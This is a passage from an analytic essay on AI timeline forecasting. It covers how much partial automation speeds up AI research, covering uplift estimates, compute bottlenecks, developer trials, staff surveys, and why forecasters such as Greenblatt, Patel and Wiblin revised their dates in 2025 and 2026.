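E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the level at which AI can automate half the tasks, and v is how fast automation spreads as effective compute grows. AI multiplies researchers' output by 1 ÷ (1 − f), the lower limit in Davidson's model. The model leaves out faster-than-exponential growth of horizons and never reaches full automation, yet its median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032.

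This rough agreement with the AI Futures Model is weaker support than it appears. Kwa spent about 15 hours on his model and based its inputs on educated guesses from other forecasts and people he asked. His milestone also differs because it covers AI research as a whole and stops short of 100%.

The question of shape also affects Kwa's model, through the value of v. His range for 1/v, from 1.5 to 4.2, means that going from 50% automation to 99% takes 3.0 to 8.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute. At the model's starting growth rate of 13-fold a year, that would take 2.7 to 7.5 years. This range is much narrower than 21 years, but still about as wide as the revision from AI 2027's model to its successor. Kwa suggests narrowing it by repeatedly measuring how much AI speeds up real research, which Kokotajlo also considers a better trend to extrapolate than time horizons.

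## The assumed speedup from partly automated AI research

Long before AI can do a researcher's whole job, it can bring a milestone closer by helping people build the next system. Every forecast that includes this feedback loop therefore needs an estimate of how much AI speeds up research while it can do only part of the work. Corrections to this estimate accounted for about two of the five years in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 revision. Some of the disagreement about the estimate is factual, but some arises because people use "uplift" for quantities that differ severalfold and easily overestimate how many years faster research saves.

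### From faster coding to faster AI progress

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programming. Uplift to research labour covers everything researchers do, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, defines this broader uplift as the X at which a company would be indifferent between keeping AI and having all its employees work X times faster without it.

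Uplift to software progress is smaller than uplift to labour, because better algorithms come from experiments, which need computation as well as people. Uplift to overall AI progress is smaller still, because part of that progress comes from larger training runs, and faster researchers do not expand the data centres those runs need.

A calculation that begins with Anthropic's code shows how much is lost at each step. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2024. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, asked what this implies for researchers. If coding took up a share β of their time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard formula from economics (the Cobb-Douglas production function) gives:

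researcher uplift = (increase in code output)^β

Kwa set β to 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The remaining steps use Greenblatt's rules of thumb that software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 and that about two thirds of AI progress comes from software.

| Quantity | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | Reported by Anthropic | 8× |
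| Research labour | 8^0.5 | 2.83× |
| Software progress, with compute fixed | 2.83^0.55 | 1.77× |
| All AI progress | ⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓ | 1.51× |

So an eightfold increase in code makes AI progress about 50% faster. Greenblatt considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and over that range the speedup is between 24% and 71%.

Kwa had a good reason to start from the amount of code instead of the speed of coding. Converting a coding speedup into researcher uplift requires knowing how easily code replaces other work, but an eightfold increase in code gives a similar uplift either way. If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers who can code faster will spend less time on it, and AI must speed up coding about 23-fold for them to produce eight times as much code. If code can easily replace other work, they will spend almost all their time coding, and a 4.2-fold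 speedup is enough. The researcher uplift is 2.75 in the first case and 3.07 in the second.

The agreement is partly luck. When output increases by a factor of M, the effect of substitutability on the result is roughly proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M. This is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, which happens to be close to eight.

The lines-of-code data are less reliable than the algebra applied to them. AI may write more lines for the same function, as it seems to have done in METR's 2025 trial of AI tools, where Kwa estimates the increase at 1.22-fold to 2.57-fold. It probably also helps more with unimportant code than with important code. Adjusting for the second problem lowers the researcher uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7, and adjusting for both lowers it to about 2. On the other hand, the calculation counts only AI's help with code. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though some of his colleagues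 at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

### Why doubling research saves less than a year

Software gets harder to improve as it gets better. With an exponent λ added to research input, the earlier equation for this becomes:

yearly growth in software efficiency = k × I^λ × S^(−β)

Here, I is research input, S is the efficiency already reached, k is a constant, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. (This β is unrelated to the share of time spent coding.) If λ is below 1, doubling the input less than doubles the immediate pace of improvement, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work. The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, is the number of times software efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of input.

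If AI permanently doubled research input, a ten-year wait for a milestone that depended only on software would shrink to five years, assuming λ is 1 and there are no diminishing returns.

With Davidson's return of 1.25, the doubling produces a one-time gain that eventually leaves software about 2.4 times (2^1.25) better than it would have been. If software was already improving threefold a year, it would have made the same gain in about 0.8 years (log 2.4 ÷ log 3). The milestone therefore arrives about 0.8 years sooner whether it was five years away or 20, provided the gain has time to build up.

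Most of the gain comes early. These figures use λ = 1 and β = 0.8:

| Years after input doubles | Pace of progress compared with before | Software compared with no doubling | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2× | 1× | None |
| 1 | 1.26× | 1.8× | 0.5 years |
| 2 | 1.09× | 2.1× | 0.7 years |
| 5 | 1.01× | 2.4× | 0.8 years |

Forecasters would greatly overestimate the effect if they measured the pace in the first weeks and assumed it would last. The AI Futures Project's April 2025 model in effect made that assumption.

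The time saved also depends on how fast progress would otherwise be. If software were improving only twofold a year, the same doubling would save 1.25 years. The saving shrinks if training compute is also growing, because larger training runs would soon have supplied the same gain. With effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, a 2.4-fold gain saves less than five months.

AI will probably more than double research input, and each further doubling adds at most another 0.8 years of software progress. An eightfold increase would add at most 2.4 years. Early automation can therefore still move a median by years, but only if it greatly increases research input well before the milestone.

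### The shortage of experiment compute

Researchers who work ten times faster cannot run ten times as many experiments on the same chips. How much this holds them back depends on whether they can find other ways to make progress, such as designing smaller experiments or choosing them more carefully. In the AI Futures Model's formula for combining compute and labour, the parameter p describes this. A positive p means that one can largely replace the other, and a negative p means that each needs the other. With equal weights and fixed compute, the formula gives these increases in research effort:

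| Value of p | Tenfold labour | Hundredfold labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3× | 30× | No limit |
| Near 0 | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |
| −0.15 | 2.9× | 6.8× | About 100× |
| −1 | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2× |

A tenfold increase in labour has about the same effect whether p is zero or −0.15, the model's median value. If p were −1, however, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort, and early automation would hardly change a timeline median.

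The historical data are limited and do not settle the value. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of this kind of function to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and labour were good substitutes in one version but complements in the other, which accounted for experiments near the frontier needing more compute as models grow.

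Forecasters' views of this bottleneck differ as much as the estimates do. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of AI progress takes a labour uplift of about 5.3, and he understands the figure in the AI Futures Project's model to be about 8. Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 system card (a report published with a new model) that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. If it had in mind the fourfold uplift from its staff survey, a doubling would take an uplift of about 40. With the rest of Greenblatt's formula unchanged, that would lower the labour exponent from 0.55 to 0.25. Greenblatt doubted that Anthropic's statement was right and asked the company to publish its reasoning.

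### Between today's uplift and full automation

Forecasters have some evidence about AI's effect on research today, and they can reason about what full automation would do. Research is only partly automated for most of the time between now and the forecast date, so the forecast depends on the speedup they assume for that period.

The bug in the April 2025 model's speedup formula shows how much this matters. The table compares the rule in the code with the one Lifland intended, at different points on the way to the Superhuman Coder, with distance measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute:

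| Distance covered | Halfway means halfway in log uplift | Halfway means halfway in log (uplift − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1× | 1.1× |
| 25% | 1.8× | 1.3× |
| 50% | 3.1× | 1.9× |
| 75% | 5.1× | 3.5× |
| 100% | 8.5× | 8.5× |

Ignoring diminishing returns, software progress that would take ten years without AI takes 3.9 years under the first rule and 5.3 under the second. The 1.4-year gap comes entirely from the shape of the curve, since both rules give the same speedup at present and at full automation.

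Lifland's intended rule has some theoretical support. The S-shaped automation curve and the speedup formula in Kwa's simpler timelines model together imply:

uplift − 1 = (E ÷ E₅₀)^v

E ÷ E₅₀ is effective compute relative to the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is the steepness of the curve. Each order of magnitude of effective compute multiplies the part of uplift above 1 by the same factor, as the rule requires, so uplift stays small for a long time and then becomes large quite suddenly. The result depends on the assumed S-curve, whose upper half nobody has observed.

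The share of tasks is also only part of what matters. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that the speedup also depends on how good AI is at the tasks it does and on how strongly the remaining tasks hold research back. For a fixed research budget, and for one moderately strong bottleneck (θ = −1 in his notation), his model reduces to:

speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − γ) + γ ÷ √A]²

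γ is the share of tasks that AI does, and A is how much more it achieves per dollar than people do at those tasks. If AI does half the tasks four times as cheaply, research speeds up by a factor of 1.8. Making AI 100 times as cheap at the same tasks raises this to 3.3, and no improvement at those tasks can raise it above 4. Extending AI's fourfold advantage to 90% of tasks also gives 3.3. Striking results on tasks that AI already does well may therefore say little about the pace of research.

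Time horizons do not solve the interpolation problem either. METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so a person will need longer to fix each failure. METR suggests recording how much time people spend prompting, waiting for and checking AI on tasks of different lengths.

### Trials with software developers

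METR's randomised trial of early 2025 is the best-known measurement of how much AI speeds up coding. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks, mostly jobs of an hour or two, from open-source projects they already worked on. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

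METR (2026) reported on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from its next trial, which began in August 2025. The ten developers who had taken part before needed 18% less time with AI, an uplift of about 1.2. The new recruits needed 4% less, an uplift of 1.04. Both confidence intervals include no effect and a slight slowdown.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50, so those most enthusiastic about AI tended not to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

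*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) is an outside attempt to account for the missing people and tasks. It estimates a speedup of about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour AI. This suggests that correcting for moderate selection alone would not raise the trial's estimate to a doubling of speed, but it cannot rule out much larger gains among developers who refused to take part.

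### Surveys and estimates from AI companies

Staff surveys give much higher figures. The AI Futures Project interpreted Anthropic's surveys as showing that coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The later figure comes from March 2026, when Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about fourfold. Anthropic said the true uplift was probably somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

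The surveys in between do not form a smooth series. *wunan's Shortform* quotes a thread that gives a median of 2 and a mean above 3 for heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5. A comment on the forum version of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a median of 2 and a mean of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4.6, with answers from 1.3 to 8. Each survey had fewer than 20 respondents. The reported rise to 4 may therefore partly reflect who answered and how they understood the question.

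The same comment quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February 2026 that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. If he meant AI progress as a whole, this implies a labour uplift of about 1.45 to 1.6 under Greenblatt's formula. In April, Greenblatt guessed 1.55 for all technical work and 1.75 for research engineering. The AI Futures Project later cited his private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour. Both men's figures are estimates, not measurements, but their agreement makes Amodei's 15% to 20% easier to reconcile with claims by staff that they produced twice as much.

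METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, most of them outside the leading AI companies, about the value of their work as well as its speed. They said AI tripled their speed but raised the value of their work only by a factor of 1.4 to 2. On one value question, the median multiplier was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two measures. It could see the public output of two, and concluded that both had overstated the value.

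The assumed speedup can also be checked against records of finished work. Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long each contribution to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, would have taken an engineer without AI. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days with more than 24 hours' worth of output rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else.

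By autumn 2026, Anthropic was still reporting no break in the trend. In July, it said that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, described the model's ability to speed up research as "in line with current trends". Neither statement implies that AI sped up research labour only slightly, because the threshold is a doubling of overall progress and the trend was already rising.

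### Why surveys and trials disagree

The results differ partly because they cover different people and tools. The first trial tested early-2025 AI tools with developers who knew their projects very well, while the survey with the fourfold median covered staff at an AI company who were using a much stronger model a year later. Both results could be accurate for the groups they covered.

People also overestimate their gains. The 2025 trial is the only study cited by METR that compared estimated and measured effects for the same people and tasks. Developers in that trial overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. An error of that size would reduce a reported twofold speedup to perhaps 1.6-fold. It would not explain a reported fourfold speedup, although larger claims may well contain larger errors.

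Surveys and trials could disagree even if everyone reported their time perfectly, because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days. The speedup on that task is real, but the researcher would not have built the dashboard without AI, and it may have added little to the project. In its work on task substitution, METR (2026) distinguishes between the speedup on tasks people used to do, the speedup on tasks they do now, and the increase in value. Surveys that ask about current tasks tend to give the highest figure. The second trial has the opposite problem because developers withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

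METR also discusses an estimate for the whole economy, in which a large speedup adds little to output because it covers few tasks. In this estimate, Claude is regularly used for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. This fivefold speedup raises total output by only about 17%, and METR thinks even this is probably too high.

An uplift between 1.5 and 2.5 seems to fit the evidence best for research labour at the leading companies in spring 2026. The trials are too old, and their selection problems too severe, to justify a figure near 1. A true fourfold uplift would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement, and the surveys' weaknesses make them poor evidence for it.

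### What each figure would mean for a median

Uplift affects a forecast because it speeds up research and because it is evidence of how capable AI already is. The table shows only the effect of faster research. The calculation uses Greenblatt's formula, a return of 1.25 and threefold yearly software progress, and holds uplift at its present level.

| Uplift to research labour | Software progress | All AI progress | Most that software can gain |
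|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04×, new recruits in METR's second trial | 1.02× | 1.01× | Under 2 weeks |
| 1.2×, returning developers | 1.11× | 1.07× | 1.4 months |
| 1.7×, Greenblatt | 1.34× | 1.23× | 4 months |
| 2.5×, Kwa | 1.66× | 1.44× | 7 months |
| 4×, Anthropic's staff survey | 2.14× | 1.76× | 10 months |

The first two rows apply a coding uplift to all research labour, which overstates its effect. Even so, if uplift stops growing, moving from the lowest measurement to the highest changes the timeline by less than a year.

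Greenblatt said that if he came to believe in a fourfold labour uplift, his median for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3, and his median for AI that matches human researchers from five years away to 2.5. Almost all of the change would come from concluding that AI was already closer to those milestones, rather than from expecting faster progress afterwards.

The AI Futures Project has since used uplift in this way to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. If the part of uplift above 1 grows exponentially, a starting figure of 1.04 is about six doublings behind a starting figure of 4. At the five months per doubling that Kokotajlo assumed in August 2026, the gap is about two and a half years. A revision attributed to "more uplift" could therefore mean that the forecaster changed either the assumed strength of the feedback loop or their estimate of how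 advanced AI already is, and only the first is a change in their view of how research automation works.

### How large the early speedup could get

The main argument for a large speedup before full automation is that most AI research is routine. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, find out what breaks and fix it. AI has become very good at parts of this routine work. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

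Anthropic acknowledges two objections that sceptics can raise: people still choose the goal, and the work that isn't automated soon limits the pace. As its staff produced more code, reviewing it became a bottleneck. Anthropic also tested research judgement by showing models the moments before a researcher chose a wrong direction. An AI judge preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the researcher's 64% of the time. But when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Anthropic answers that even without good judgement, AI lets each person direct far more work. That supports a substantial uplift, though Jones's formula shows why it need not be enormous.

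*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) gives a different reason for caution. It compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot that picks the apples on the lowest branches. The robot picks these quickly, but its early pace is a poor guide to how fast it can pick the rest. An early burst of discoveries could therefore overstate the lasting speedup. This objection would be weaker if each new model could find harder improvements than the last, but only repeated measurements on fresh problems could show that.

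The dispute over compute is about whether small experiments are enough. Josephson argues that the benefits of the most valuable algorithms appear only in large training runs, so extra researchers would find them slowly without extra chips. Davidson replies that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer organisations can now afford experiments at the largest scale. Josephson partly agrees but notes that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips. Davidson's point weakens the claim that early speedups need frontier-scale experiments, but it does not show how much progress a company could make if its compute stopped growing.

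Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, which by Greenblatt's exponents raises research input about 1.6-fold annually even without more labour. If compute grew eightfold in two years while labour uplift reached 3.5, research input would be about five times as large. But much of that growth in compute is already part of the historical trend, and has gone into keeping progress steady as ideas became harder to find. A forecaster who counts it again as acceleration will predict too early a date.

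*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* identifies the effect of AI's capabilities on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the feedback loop. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of its authors, find no overwhelming evidence for any one bottleneck and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They want AI companies to release more internal data. One useful figure would be the share of time that researchers now spend coding. Kwa shows that forecasters could use this share and the amount of code to calculate how easily code replaces other research work, which they currently have to guess.

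## Events of 2025 given as reasons for later dates

Early in 2025, many people came to believe that very capable AI was close because of OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By autumn, many of them had moved their dates later again. The AI Futures Project did so largely because it had corrected its model. Other forecasters pointed to what had or had not happened in AI development.

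Three of them explained their reasons at length. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website in June 2025. Ryan Greenblatt made a different case that August in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published by Redwood Research (2025). In January 2026, Wiblin (2026) reviewed the whole swing in timelines for 80,000 Hours in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*

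| Development | Cited by | What they observed | Input it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker returns to pretraining (learning to predict text) | Greenblatt | GPT-5 did not seem to use a much better pretrained model | Capability gained from larger training runs |
| GPT-5 close to the existing trend | Greenblatt | A time horizon of about two hours, when eight had seemed possible | Doubling time of the horizon |
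| Limits to reinforcement learning and longer thinking | Greenblatt, Wiblin | Large gains that had started from almost nothing and would cost far more to repeat | Future doubling time |
| Weak generalisation from maths and code | Wiblin | Better reasoning, but little improvement at everyday errands | Training requirement for broad milestones |
| No continual learning | Patel, Wiblin | Models did not improve with experience on the job | Training requirement, or a separate obstacle |
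| Limits on compute growth | All three | Too few chips, too little power and too little money to keep up the pace beyond about 2030 | Growth of compute in later years |

Two of these concerns have counterparts in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 breakdown. Slower growth of time horizons at 80% reliability added 0.6 years, and slower projected growth of compute and staff added about a year. The other four changed forecasters' judgement but were not inputs to a published equation, so they have no comparable figures in years.

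### Greenblatt's update after GPT-5

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought AI might improve unusually fast that year as companies expanded reinforcement learning and got larger training runs to work. In that scenario, the best models would have had a 50% time horizon of about eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. At the pace Greenblatt expected from then on, the difference amounts to ten months of progress.

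GPT-5 was no sign of a slowdown, however. Greenblatt put the doubling time of the horizon at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. He suspected that a single jump, OpenAI's o3, explained the faster pace, and he assumed 170 days for the next two years. Two extrapolations follow from that figure:

- The 50% horizon grows from 2 hours 17 minutes to two working weeks in about five doublings, which takes until the start of 2028.
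- The 80% horizon grows from 26 minutes to one working month in 8.6 doublings, which takes four years, until August 2029.

The second date would be late 2028 if the doubling time is 135 days, or mid-2030 if it is 210 days. Greenblatt chose month-long tasks because he thought AI might start to speed up AI research substantially at that point. He expected automating research engineering to take about two more years, and automating AI research as a whole to take another three to 18 months. Adding these together gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033.

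In response to the events of 2025, he lowered his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, but his probability for the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%. His median moved about eight months later, assuming probability accumulates after 2033 at the average rate of the previous four years.

His doubts about training methods made him less willing to trust any trend to continue for four years, though they did not change the 170-day figure. GPT-5's apparent reliance on an older kind of pretrained model suggested that OpenAI expected more from reinforcement learning than from further pretraining. But reinforcement learning might also run into diminishing returns if the underlying model stopped improving, and companies had not been scaling up reinforcement learning for long enough to tell. A reader objected that OpenAI might just have wanted a model that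 could compete on price. That objection weakens the inference about pretraining but does not affect the year-long trend in time horizons.

Greenblatt also thought another year of rapid doubling was a reason for an earlier date, since the trend then seemed more likely to last until 2033. But he thought the absence of unusually fast progress outweighed this.

His influence on Kokotajlo is harder to establish. Kokotajlo's median had already reached 2028 before GPT-5 came out, and he later changed it mainly because he trusted the AI Futures Project's new model more than his intuition. The two also disagreed, according to Greenblatt's post. Kokotajlo gave a 35% chance that accelerating growth would halve the average doubling time before AI reached month-long tasks, while Greenblatt gave 10% to 15%. Greenblatt also expected a longer gap between AI reaching month-long tasks and automating research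 engineering.

Greenblatt thanked Kokotajlo, among others, for comments or discussion on Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which gave Anthropic's forecast a 6% chance of coming true. Such discussion could have changed Kokotajlo's views, but it is not enough to attribute part of his revision to Greenblatt.

### Patel and learning on the job

Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. He rated their work tidying transcripts, picking clips and co-writing essays five out of ten. A model could learn his preferences within a session but lost them when the session ended. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving written notes for the next student.

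He argued that human workers are useful largely because they learn from small failures and build up knowledge of a particular job. He thought that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Two Anthropic researchers had told him that, even without further progress, companies could automate white-collar work within five years by collecting data on each task.

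He gave two dates at which he would accept an even bet:

- 2028 for AI that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts.
- 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

Patel wrote that his experience with the models had lengthened his timelines. He gave no earlier dates for the same milestones, so the size of the revision is unknown.

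Compute-based models have no input for continual learning. A forecaster could raise the training requirement, on the view that a larger system would eventually learn well enough, or treat continual learning as a separate problem that researchers have to solve. The choice matters because if it is a research problem, AI that speeds up research would also help solve it sooner.

Kokotajlo made this argument in a comment on the essay. He put human-like learning at the end of 2028. He wrote that once AI could automate coding and then research, innovations that people intuitively expected in 2032 would arrive within the same year. Greenblatt also commented. His median was about 2032, like Patel's, but he thought the shortfall was a matter of degree. He thought models were worse than people at judging their own work and learned less from each example, but that both weaknesses were shrinking. He added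 that other problems, such as plain confusion, usually held models back in software engineering.

### How much of this was news

Wiblin distinguished new technical results from old worries that had become more prominent. The most important new result was that reasoning did not generalise as well as people had hoped. Training models to follow instructions had made them more helpful at almost everything, so it seemed possible that training on maths and code would also carry over to messier work. The maths and code training made models much better at those subjects but did not enable them to book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had pushed his timeline later, because it ruled out one way that AI could have improved unexpectedly fast.

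Wiblin's other new results concerned compute. Drawing on analyses by the philosopher Toby Ord, he said that more than two thirds of the gain from reasoning models came from giving them longer to think. A company could go from no thinking time to a minute per question, but there were not enough chips to give every question 100 minutes. Ord also estimated that reinforcement learning might use compute only a millionth as efficiently as pretraining, because the model has to generate long attempts at each problem and the only feedback is whether the final answer was right.

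Forecasters had known for years about the older worries, which included slow adoption by businesses, poor learning on the job, and the parts of AI research that are not coding. Cotra's 2020 report assumed that spending growth would slow. In 2023 she mentioned that AI systems learned poorly during use, and Davidson's model from that year allowed for unautomated tasks and for ideas becoming harder to find. Forecasters who had already included such a limit had no reason to change their forecast when other people began to discuss it.

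A year without progress is still some evidence for a later date. Suppose a forecaster thinks continual learning has the same chance of being solved each year until it is solved, and gives even odds of a solution within seven years. If a year passes without one, the median is still seven years away, so the forecast date moves back by one year. Patel's estimate barely changed in 2025. In December he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, a range that includes his earlier date of 2032.

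*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes a new argument from Patel. AI companies were paying for practice environments that taught models to use web browsers and Excel. He argued that this spending would be pointless if models were soon going to learn such skills for themselves, and he took it as a sign that they were not. But a company might pay for skills it can sell this year even if it expects a better method next year, so the spending is weak evidence about when that method will arrive.

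Wiblin cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose date for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 over the year, as a measure of the change in mood. He was not confident in his explanation, because AI companies had repeatedly exhausted one way of using compute to make AI more capable and then found another, and nobody could tell whether they would do so again.

### What happened to the reasons in 2026

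Opinion was already changing when Wiblin's account appeared. The programmer Simon Willison reported that in October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said the "year of agents" would really take a decade. Two months later, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The main cause of this change was Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers found they could trust with substantial projects. Wiblin returned to the subject in July in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* and described his January episode as possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

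By then METR's 50% horizon had been doubling every four months since mid-2024. Greenblatt calculates that at that rate, models would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in mid-2028, about a year earlier than he had estimated. In late 2025 he had extrapolated a 50% horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. By July the best models were already completing many tasks of 12 to 24 hours, and METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test them.

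Anthropic's Claude Mythos seems to have been a much larger model trained from scratch, with perhaps five times as many parameters as its predecessors. On Anthropic's own capabilities index, it delivered about six months of progress in three months. Progress then returned to its earlier rate over the next two months. Wiblin interprets this to mean that a larger pretraining run still brings a jump in capabilities but does not permanently raise the rate of progress. This counts against the idea that pretraining had stopped producing gains, although the evidence is only two data points from one company.

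**Inference cost.** Wiblin withdrew much of his argument that inference cost was a reason for later dates. A Redwood Research analysis found that AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of the cost of hiring a person. Models produced far longer chains of reasoning, but mostly because people were giving them bigger tasks, which would also take a person longer.

The concern about generalisation held up better. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put AI models in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and its AI manager ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. On AA-Briefcase, a test of month-long office projects, the best model met every requirement in only about 3% of tasks. Wiblin noted that nobody could measure whether the gap between AI performance on tidy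 and messy work was narrowing.

Overall, Wiblin's timelines shortened by about a year. He had seen no progress on continual learning, but models had become useful agents without it.

### Greenblatt's reversal

By March 2026, Greenblatt had raised his estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 to about 26%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. This was almost the same as his January 2025 estimate, which he had later lowered to 15%.

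Several strong models in a row had exceeded Greenblatt's expectations, and he expected a large increase in training compute in 2026 to bring large returns. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years. Claude had written a C compiler almost entirely by itself. In his own trials on two very large projects, AI did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work, though the code was of low quality.

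These were tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are cheap and easy to check. An AI can write a set of tests for such a project and then keep working until its program passes them. It can succeed despite many bad decisions, because the tests will expose most of them. Companies can also use these tests in training. Greenblatt estimated that the 50% time horizon on these tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be four times as long.

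He concluded that AI was more capable in general than he had thought, and that growth on these tasks was already faster than exponential. The acceleration had started somewhat earlier than his median estimate. This only partly supports Kokotajlo's side of their 2025 disagreement, because it concerns a favourable kind of task and 50% reliability instead of 80%.

Greenblatt was less sure how much this would speed up AI research, where testing an idea often requires an expensive experiment and interpreting the result takes judgement. On one difficult research task, his system made between a few days' and just over a week's progress. It chose poor ideas and spent most of its time on small adjustments. He thought judgement depended largely on pretraining and was improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks.

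He now gave a median of early 2031 for "AI R&D parity", the point at which a leading company would be better off dismissing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. His probabilities in August had implied a median of late 2033 for full automation of AI research. Part of this difference of more than two years arises because parity is somewhat easier to reach than full automation.

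### Patel's change of mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030. Such a system would presumably also learn a job as well as a person does, so his implied date for that milestone has moved from 2032 to 2030 or earlier.

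His main new evidence was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026 OpenAI's AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. As late as July, Wiblin had thought AI's mathematical results were ambiguous evidence about timelines and had been a little surprised there weren't more of them.

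Patel argues that this kind of ability matters even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want new concepts and understanding, which a long list of solved problems may not provide. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a method makes its models better, so it can gain a lot from a system that keeps trying combinations of known ideas, even if that system never proposes a new theory.

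Ord objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answered that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either. Another critic, Cindy Wu, wrote that much of the work in AI research is deciding what to measure. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

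The mathematical results are strong evidence that AI can solve very hard problems when success is clearly defined. They are weaker evidence about research that needs large experiments, because checking a proof takes far fewer resources than a training run.

Patel still argues, as he did in 2025, that poor learning ability makes models less useful. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor. He now expects automated researchers to remove this weakness by making as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. Kokotajlo had made essentially the same argument in the comments on Patel's 2025 essay. The change therefore belongs under the assumed speedup from automated AI research and its timing, because it does not reflect any progress on continual learning.

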